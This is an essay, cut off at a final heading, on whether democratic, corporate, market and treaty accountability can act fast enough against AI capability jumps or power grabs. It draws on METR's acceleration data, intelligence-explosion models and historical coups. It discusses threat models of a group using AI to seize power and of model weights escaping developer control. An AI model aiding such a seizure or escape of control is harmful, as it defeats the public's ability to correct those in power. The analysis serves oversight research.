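# Can elections, shareholder votes, markets and treaty reviews act in time to check the holders of advanced AI?

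## How to tell whether an accountability channel is fast enough

An accountability channel is a procedure through which people outside a decision can punish, correct or remove those who made it. For example, citizens vote, shareholders elect directors, investors and customers take their money elsewhere, and governments that have signed a treaty meet to review how well its members have kept it.

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a few officials oversee those companies or use what they make. The question is whether outsiders could check these people quickly enough if something went badly wrong. Speed matters because of two kinds of event. In a capability jump, AI capabilities grow much faster than the recent trend. In a power grab, officials, a company or a small group illegitimately seize control of a state or of decisive means of force. Either might take less time than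 the gap between two elections, though how fast each could happen is an empirical question.

### The four channels

A constitution or statute sets the interval between elections: two years for the US House of Representatives, four for the US president, and at most five for the British House of Commons. Voters can remove politicians from office, but they cannot themselves order a company to stop training a model, and a new law has to wait until the winners have taken office and passed it. A vote also covers a politician's whole record, so voters weigh their anger about AI against their other grievances.

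Shareholders vote once a year, at a company's annual meeting. They elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, and vote on proposals, many of which do not bind management. Shareholders may do little with these powers to benefit the public. The political scientists Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, saw little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders.

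In markets, investors can sell, lenders can ask for higher interest and customers can leave on any working day, without waiting for a meeting. These actions make capital more expensive for a firm or reduce its sales. Grant and Keohane insist that the firm is answering to investors and consumers, not to an abstract force called "the market". This distinction is useful because it raises the question of what those people know and want.

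A treaty's member governments make the decisions at its review conference. Members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the best-known case, hold one every five years. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block the outcome, and they usually produce a document of agreed findings and promises. The conference cannot fine a member or remove its leaders. That kind of pressure has to come from governments acting alone or through the United Nations Security Council.

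### What counts as accountability

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires only that a sanction be possible. Openness alone is not accountability, because without a possible sanction the actor is only providing information.

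Elections and treaty reviews fit this definition reasonably well, though treaty reviews carry weak consequences. Markets fit it badly. A listed company must publish accounts, but investors can sell without questioning anyone, and customers can leave without hearing any justification. Grant and Keohane nonetheless include markets among their seven mechanisms of accountability. This wider usage is better here, because losing capital can constrain a company even if nobody has asked it to explain itself.

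Both works treat accountability as something that happens after the fact. Grant and Keohane contrast it with checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring several parties to agree to it. They count the US president's veto as a check and impeachment as accountability. Bovens draws the line elsewhere and lists a forum's power to block or amend a decision among the possible consequences. Whichever label is used, it matters a good deal whether outsiders can block a decision or only respond to it afterward.

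An accountability channel may make it possible to stop an act, reverse it, or only punish it. Directors can stop a merger by refusing to approve it, but only if they hear of the plan before it goes through. A new parliament can reverse its predecessor's law by repealing it, as long as the law's effects can still be undone. A fine or a fall in the share price punishes an act without undoing it. One channel can do more than one of these things. For example, voters who throw out a government punish it, and they may also install people who will reverse its decisions. Stopping and reversing an act have deadlines, but punishment can be worth having even when it comes late.

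### The parts of a response time

A channel's response time is the time from a harmful or dangerous act until the channel has changed what the actor can do. It has several parts with different causes.

The detection lag is the time between an act and when those who could respond learn of it. It can continue after the first news, because outsiders also need to know whom to blame. Many people contribute to decisions in large organisations, and Bovens describes how hard it is from outside to work out who contributed what. The waiting time then runs until the next scheduled occasion on which the channel can decide. Lead time is how long before a vote or meeting a matter must be submitted, so a matter that comes to light after the deadline has to wait for the following occasion. The voters, directors or governments then need time to decide. The execution lag is the time between their decision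 and its effect.

Written as a sum, the response time is

T = D + W + C + E

where D is the detection lag, W the wait for the first occasion that the matter can still reach, C the time spent deciding and E the execution lag. If occasions come at a regular interval I and the lead time is L, then W lies between L and L + I. It averages L + I/2 when the news is equally likely to break on any day. A company with a yearly meeting and a four-month deadline for proposals therefore has a wait of anywhere from 4 to 16 months, and 10 on average. With no lead time at all, the average wait is two years for an election held every four years and two and a half for a treaty review held every five. For a liquid market W is close to zero, which leaves D, C and E to determine how quickly anything changes.

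Economists worked out a similar division for government policy. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) proposed automatic rules for taxes, spending and the money supply. To defend them, he split the delay in any policy response into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Later economists called the first two parts together the inside lag and the third the outside lag. Usage varies somewhat; Cagan and Schwartz, for instance, start the inside lag only when the central bank supplies reserves to the banks.

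Friedman observed that an automatic reaction, such as unemployment benefit payments that rise when people lose their jobs, has no recognition lag, and that good administration can make the lag between recognition and action negligible. The counterpart in accountability is a tripwire, a condition fixed in advance that triggers a stated response without a new decision.

The second is that a quick decision may have a slow effect. A central bank can buy or sell securities promptly, yet Friedman expected the effects of such operations to take the longest to appear, while government spending takes long to start but then creates jobs almost at once. He called much of this analysis "highly conjectural", but the same pattern is plausible for the four channels. A share price can fall in an afternoon without changing any decision inside the company for months, and a law that took two years to pass can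 bind on the day it comes into force.

Lags also vary from case to case. Hamburger, in *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy* (1971), quotes Friedman's finding that, over 18 business cycles, peaks in money growth came an average of about 16 months before peaks in business, but the gap in individual cycles ranged from 6 to 29 months. Other economists disputed both the length and the spread. If accountability lags vary nearly as widely, an average response time is a poor guide to a single emergency, and channels have to be compared by how likely each is to act in time.

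### A bank failure, with dates

An accountability channel can be slow even when it does not have to wait for a yearly meeting. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a useful example because its supervisors did not depend on such a meeting and the delays are on record. The California bank served mostly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-dated securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

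The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed the failure. In the covering letter, it blamed the managers, the directors who had not held them to account, and its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough (Federal Reserve, 2023). The dates below come from the review's *Executive Summary* and the list of findings in its chapter on supervision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
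| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how the bank manages liquidity, its ability to pay depositors on demand |
| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors issue three findings on the board, internal audit and the risk-management programme |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank, for the first time since 2017 |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors issue a finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling |
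| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
| 10 March 2023 | California's regulator closes the bank |

Waiting for a scheduled occasion explains only part of the sixteen months between the liquidity findings and the closure. Washington gave the supervisory team a six-month waiver for its first full set of ratings, and the team seems to have wanted the results of a review planned for 2023 before it escalated. But supervisors of a bank this size meet its managers weekly, monthly or quarterly, and at other times when they see cause.

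Most of the delay came in deciding what to do and getting problems fixed. In late 2021 staff were unsure whether they could reasonably lower a rating that colleagues had set at satisfactory that July, and they sought consensus while gathering more evidence. From 2022 they spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The execution lag was even longer. According to the Federal Reserve's list, all six liquidity findings from November 2021 were still open when the bank closed. The bank's directors were also slow to detect the trouble, because managers did not give them a proper picture of it until November 2022, although the bank had repeatedly failed its internal liquidity tests since July.

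The depositors withdrew more in one day than the $19 billion that customers of Washington Mutual, a much larger bank that failed in 2008, had withdrawn in 16 days. The managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next morning. This market response had almost no waiting or execution lag, but it came after the losses had built up for a year, and it destroyed the bank without correcting anything.

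The case shows that people with the power to act, and frequent chances to use it, can take more than a year to deal with a problem they have already written down. Quarterly shareholder meetings would do little for a company whose owners learn of a danger late or spend months agreeing what to do about it. The case covers only one bank, so it cannot show how common such delays are, and supervisors are not one of the four channels.

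An accountability channel can also act too quickly. Grant and Keohane describe Greenpeace's 1995 campaign against Shell's plan to dispose of its Brent Spar installation in the North Sea, which Greenpeace alleged held 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace then had to admit that it had greatly overestimated the amount, and an independent certification body broadly confirmed Shell's figure. Greenpeace's supporters acted on too little proof, unlike the supervisors in California, who wanted more than they had time to gather.

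### The window

An accountability channel is fast enough if it changes what the actor can do before the window closes. The window opens when a capability jump or power grab begins, and closes when ordinary means, such as votes, court orders and new laws, can no longer reverse it.

The end of the window is the right deadline because such an event can remove the conditions that the channels depend on. An election result binds a president only while soldiers, judges and officials will carry it out. Once enough of them obey the president instead, the next election may still be held on schedule but not decide who holds power. With a capability jump, the problem may be that the model has spread. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and if someone has copied that file beyond the developer's control, shareholders cannot get it back even by replacing the whole board. The developer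 may also have gained enough money or military importance by then that no government dares to restrain it, though this is harder to date.

A channel can gain time if outsiders notice the preparations. Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, years before the run. Someone who responds to such an early sign can use the time before the window opens as well as the window itself.

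AI may also shorten the time in which a person could intervene. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a growing gap between how fast AI multiplies actions that matter to people and how fast institutions can bring those actions under control. Human oversight usually takes place at identifiable decision points. An AI agent, a system that carries out a chain of steps by itself, may run several of those points together, so that the chance to intervene has gone by the time anyone sees the result. The essay's examples are hospitals, scientific journals and health insurers, and its concern is mainly that AI produces so much output so easily that reviewers cannot keep up. It does not estimate how long any institution takes to respond. Applying the same concern to elections or treaty reviews requires dates, because the question there is whether they happen soon enough.

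A slow channel can work without ever being used. Grant and Keohane point out that the expectation of a sanction may deter people from abusing power, and Bovens similarly notes that officials adjust their policies when they anticipate a bad verdict. This argument is strong for everyday misconduct but weaker for a power grab, because a plotter who succeeds expects to control the courts and elections that would have punished them. Deterrence then rests on the chance of failure, which depends in part on whether anyone can respond while the power grab can still be stopped.

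## How fast AI capability is growing and could grow

The time outsiders have to respond to a jump in AI capability depends on how quickly AI systems improve and how soon anyone outside the developer finds out. Evidence on both improved in 2026, when one leading company let independent researchers study its internal data. The measurements are still rough, and experts disagree about whether progress, already fast, is also speeding up.

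### The measured pace

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR collects software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score. For most of them, it pays professionals to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

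METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns against two misreadings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours, since it is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Nor does it mean that the AI can do everything a person does in two hours, because the human testers start each task without prior context, like new hires, and real work is rarely as well specified as the test tasks. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

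In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. Since 2019, the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days, or about six and a half months. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review used a doubling time of four months, which lies between the last two figures.

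The choice of tasks affects these numbers. With the older set, METR had found doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworked the analysis to allow for this, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. At a four-month doubling time, an error that large shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

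Some doublings are also harder than others. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people thirty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed much of that easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may partly explain why the 89-day figure is so short.

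METR's tests have also become too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that length, the chart can show that a model is very capable but not how far it is ahead of the last one.

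*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

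A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The small difference is weak evidence of acceleration, because the figures cover different periods and were compiled by different organisations. Both suggest that frontier AI capability has grown rapidly and fairly steadily since 2024.

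### Doublings between one vote and the next

If time horizons double every four months, they double three times between annual shareholder meetings. The table compares that rate with the slowest and fastest of METR's January estimates.

| Interval | Doublings at four months | Growth at four months | Growth at 196 days | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, between shareholder meetings | 3 | 8 times | 3.6 times | 17 times |
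| Two years, between US House elections | 6 | 64 times | 13 times | about 290 times |
| Four years, a US presidential term | 12 | about 4,000 times | about 175 times | about 87,000 times |
| Five years, between treaty reviews | 15 | about 33,000 times | about 640 times | about 1.5 million times |

The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow between one chance to act and the next if the recent rate held, which it may not. A horizon of 16 hours, multiplied by 33,000, becomes a task that would take one person about 260 years of full-time work. METR has no such tasks and could not time anyone doing them. A horizon eight times as long also doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous or useful. The table is still useful for planning around a five-year treaty cycle, because even at the slowest rate the horizon would double more than nine times before governments next met.

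The comparison is also sensitive to small changes in the pace of growth. Using the fastest estimate instead of the slowest changes the projected growth by a factor of about five over one year, but by more than 2,000 over five years. Shareholders can therefore roughly foresee the systems that will exist at their next annual meeting, while nobody can say much about those that will exist at the presidential election after next.

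### How AI research could speed itself up

All of this assumes a constant doubling time, but AI progress could accelerate if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. In a software intelligence explosion, progress accelerates without more computing power, because AI systems find better ways to train and run models on the same chips.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the loop into three steps. First, more capable models supply more and better research labour. That labour then adds to total research effort, which also includes the computing power for experiments. Finally, the extra effort produces more capable models, and the loop repeats.

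The loop can weaken at any step. A better model might be no better at research. Extra researchers, human or artificial, might sit idle waiting for experiments to run. And improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In a simple model of the loop, AI does all the research, and software quality doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software quality doubles the pace of research, because the same chips now do twice as much. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady at exactly 1 and slows below it. The table shows the effect, with a first doubling of four months chosen only for illustration.

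| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 13 months |

Small differences in r determine whether AI progress explodes or slows down, and nobody knows its value well. The value of r could also fall as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

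Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave it about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. The estimate starts when AI can fully automate AI research, and it holds computing power fixed. It depends on how much faster research goes at that moment, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software is from its limits. They presented the result as a guess.

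In the 60% case, three years of AI progress would happen between two annual shareholder meetings. A treaty with the usual five-year review cycle would more likely than not have no scheduled chance to act until after that progress had happened.

### Evidence that the loop has started

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's access covered test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and interviews with staff.

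METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's report, in which METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

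Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting them, with few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

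Davidson thinks this evidence should make people expect full automation of AI research sooner, but he changes his view of an intelligence explosion less. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which counts against the view that such shortages would stop the feedback loop early. Shortages could still appear later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if computing power stopped growing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its assessment had changed several times as it received more information.

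Other researchers drew stronger conclusions, several of which Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected much less acceleration in 2026, said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. These are personal judgements, and both men had seen only the public version of the report.

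Rodriguez also describes what continued acceleration would look like. Two years of progress now take Anthropic one year. If the speed-up kept doubling, each further two years of progress would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. That would be eight years of progress in less than 23 months, the last four in four and a half months. No one has measured a speed-up that keeps doubling, but the possibility explains why a single doubling worries people who would otherwise find it unremarkable.

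### Why the effects could be slower

The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the doubling. Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. He argues that if the jump is counted separately, Anthropic's test scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. According to Rodriguez, Shlegeris replied that METR's conclusion was not based mainly on the test scores, which were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. METR also repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, tests and models, and nearly every version gave a rate of about two.

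The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with its rivals. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models less closely to the tests. Either explanation would make the doubling partly specific to Anthropic, and so weaker evidence about the frontier as a whole. OpenAI's index of 16.4 points a year, against Epoch's 14, also implies a much smaller change.

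OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own, and its results give another reason for caution. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run models. Staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model.

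An agent that succeeds at slightly under half of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours on this kind of work. That is well below the 16 hours at which METR's tests become unreliable. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart. He blames tests that favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check. He has only a few months of data, with little from Anthropic, which has published less detail. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so even the real-work figures do not measure a fixed ability.

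In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow effects, which is that society changes only as fast as people and organisations adopt a technology. They distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and reorganise their work, and it has to go more slowly where mistakes can kill. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly capabilities improve.

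Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, where slow adoption would give elections and legislatures time to respond to job losses or a gradual shift of wealth. It is less reassuring about a jump in capability inside an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends and quickly reorganise around it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at public prices, 62% more than in September. A small group that wanted to use AI to seize power would not need widespread adoption either, only systems that worked well enough for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the group's tools would still be unreliable and that society would resist.

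### When outsiders find out

Even a fast channel cannot respond to a model that nobody outside the company knows exists. AI companies usually test and use a model internally before releasing it, and may not publish their measurements of it until after the release. Response times are therefore better measured from the end of training than from the day of release, though a developer may have useful versions before training ends.

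METR's report described three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. During those months, Anthropic also published and then revised its own view of the pace of progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's rate of progress. In an August risk report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of less than two. METR later calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, but the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

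Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. In a filing on 2 November, it warned that it might soon reach the threshold, and in another on 10 November, it announced that it had (Playtech.ro, *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*). Nicholas Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the second statement rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall pace. The technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, reports that this model alone had probably not met the threshold.

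| Date in 2026 | Inside Anthropic | In public |
|---|---|---|
| July | Training of Model 2 ends | |
| August | METR's access begins on the 12th | Anthropic reports a speed-up of less than two |
| August to September | Training of Model 3 ends | |
| September to October | Training of Model 4 ends; METR's access ends on 29 October | |
| 2 November | | Anthropic tells investors that it may soon reach its threshold |
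| 5 November | | METR describes the three models and the doubled pace |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR described Model 2 about three to four months after its training ended, a delay close to one doubling time at the four-month rate. The public waited longer to learn about the acceleration itself. Anthropic's scores began to climb faster around October 2025, and the public received an independent estimate of the change about 13 months later. By then, METR estimates, the company had made as much progress as would have taken two years at the old rate.

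People who followed only released models could easily have missed the acceleration. Thezvi concedes that those models' scores alone would suggest that Mythos was a single step up and progress otherwise continued at its old speed. The unreleased models' scores made that reading hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, to 1.9.

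Independent testing of released models adds a further delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not evaluate every model. Its results page, as updated on 8 May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate.

Anthropic's published assessments did not close the gap either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence about the risk because its sample was small and its questions were loosely framed. The later study was much more thorough, but it happened because Anthropic invited METR in. The company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

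Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Voters and investors can therefore react to a jump in capability before release only if the developer discloses it, voluntarily or because a law requires it, or if an insider tells them.

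## How long it takes to seize power

Plotters can secretly prepare to seize power, much as an AI company can keep a new model to itself. The seizure usually happens in public, so historians can date it. Past seizures took from a few hours to more than a decade, depending largely on whose obedience the plotters needed and how they got it.

### Military coups

The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a list of coups since 1950. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. In their codebook, they count an attempt as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. That rule does not measure how long the struggle lasts, but it implies that a week is usually enough to tell who has won.

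Many attempts to seize power succeed or fail within days. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a single day, 11 September 1973. In Spain, civil guards stormed parliament on the evening of 23 February 1981 and surrendered around midday on the 24th, after the king had defended the constitution on television. The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev announced their takeover on 19 August 1991 and gave up two days later.

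The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation for this speed in *Seizing Power* (2014), for which he interviewed participants in Ghanaian coups and compiled coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He argues that most soldiers want above all to avoid fighting other soldiers, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do. Once most of them expect the same outcome, the rest quickly join the likely winner, often with little bloodshed. If they remain divided over who will win, a coup can turn into a civil war, as happened in Spain after July 1936.

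On this account, the time for stopping a seizure of power ends when enough armed people have decided which side to take. Civilians can influence that decision by showing how much resistance a new regime would face, but they have hours or days to do so.

### South Korea, December 2024

In a self-coup, a leader who lawfully holds office seizes powers that the law denies them. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea attempted one on the night of 3 December 2024. Opposition parties had kept their majority in the National Assembly in an election that April, and Yoon accused them of paralysing the government and working against the state. The table gives the main steps in Korean time.

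| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December, 22:27 | President | Declares martial law on television |
| 23:25 | Army chief, as martial-law commander | Issues a decree banning political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 4 December, 00:36 | Soldiers | Break windows and enter the Assembly building |
| 00:48 | Assembly | Opens an emergency session |
| 01:02 | Assembly | All 190 members present vote to lift martial law |
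| 01:11 | Soldiers | Begin to withdraw |
| 04:30 | Cabinet | Approves the end of martial law |
| 7 December | Assembly | First impeachment vote fails, because most of the president's party stays away |
| 14 December | Assembly | Impeaches Yoon with 204 of 300 votes, which suspends his powers |
| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removes him from office |
| 3 June 2025 | Voters | Elect Lee Jae Myung, an opposition leader, as president |
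| 19 February 2026 | Seoul Central District Court | Sentences Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection |

The Assembly voted two hours and 35 minutes after the declaration, and martial law ended after about six hours. There was no detection lag, because Yoon had announced martial law himself. There was also hardly any waiting time, because the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly's members require the president to lift martial law at any time and gives him no power to suspend the Assembly.

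According to I-CONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, about 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the building, and some members climbed over the walls to get in. At 00:50, Yoon and his defence minister ordered commanders to break into the chamber and drag the members out. The soldiers had not done so when the members voted twelve minutes later.

Some officials and soldiers also held back. The deputy director of the intelligence service testified that he had refused to help arrest politicians on a list that included the leaders of both main parties. Counterintelligence troops on their way to an election commission building in Suwon slowed down or stopped at rest areas because they doubted their orders. According to an opposition lawmaker's report, some then delayed further by eating noodles at a convenience store.

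The Constitutional Court gave these people much of the credit. It wrote that the prompt vote was possible only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, Kwak (2025), a former law professor in Korea, also credits the opposition members' speed and the support they received across party lines. Neither account shows what would have happened if the soldiers had obeyed at once, but the margin was small, since they entered the building 26 minutes before the vote.

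Korean law requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but this safeguard failed. Yoon's ministers met for about five minutes, and the court found that he had not given them a proper chance to state their views.

Removing Yoon took much longer than stopping him. He kept his powers for eleven days after declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court then took 111 days to remove him, hearing 16 witnesses over 11 hearings, and voters chose his successor six months to the day after the declaration. On the night he declared martial law, voters had influence mainly through the Assembly they had elected in April. The criminal case is slower still, and the Seoul High Court will rule on Yoon's appeal on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

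Yoon denies that this was an attempt to seize power. He told the trial court that he had wanted to alert the public to the opposition's conduct and would have respected a vote against him. The court rejected this and found that he had tried to establish unchecked power for an indefinite period, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026).

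The preparations lasted far longer than the attempt. A general testified that in late December 2023 Yoon had spoken of "emergency action". According to later accounts, the defence minister and the intelligence chief told him at a dinner in March 2024 that they opposed martial law. In September, Yoon moved that minister to another post and replaced him with a former schoolmate who supported the plan. Opposition politicians publicly warned of martial law the same month, and the president's office called the claim groundless. A few insiders therefore had about eight months to act, and the public had three months after a warning it could not verify.

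### Peru and Germany

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru succeeded where Yoon failed. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and suspending parts of the constitution. The commanders of the armed forces backed him, and troops closed the Congress building. Members of Congress met elsewhere in Lima and swore in the vice-president as head of state, but soldiers and civil servants kept obeying Fujimori.

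Under pressure from foreign governments, Fujimori held an election for a new congress on 22 November, seven and a half months after the coup. Several large parties boycotted it and his supporters won. He stayed in office until 2000. Most Peruvians had approved of the coup in opinion polls, whereas Yoon was already unpopular. This difference probably influenced what soldiers in each country expected to happen.

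Hitler's takeover in Germany was slower and kept closer to legal forms. President Paul von Hindenburg lawfully appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, and police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler's appointment, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution.

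Voters had a chance to act during those 52 days, when Germany held a parliamentary election on 5 March. The Nazis won only about 44% of the vote, but by then they controlled the police in Prussia, the largest state, and could intimidate their opponents. The Enabling Act needed two-thirds of the votes in parliament. Hitler got them because the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding and the Catholic Centre Party supported him. Only the Social Democrats voted against the act.

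Even after that, the president could still legally dismiss him as chancellor. This last legal means of removing him disappeared when Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler took over the president's powers and the armed forces swore loyalty to him personally. The window lasted less than two months or about eighteen, depending on which date one chooses.

### Erosion over years

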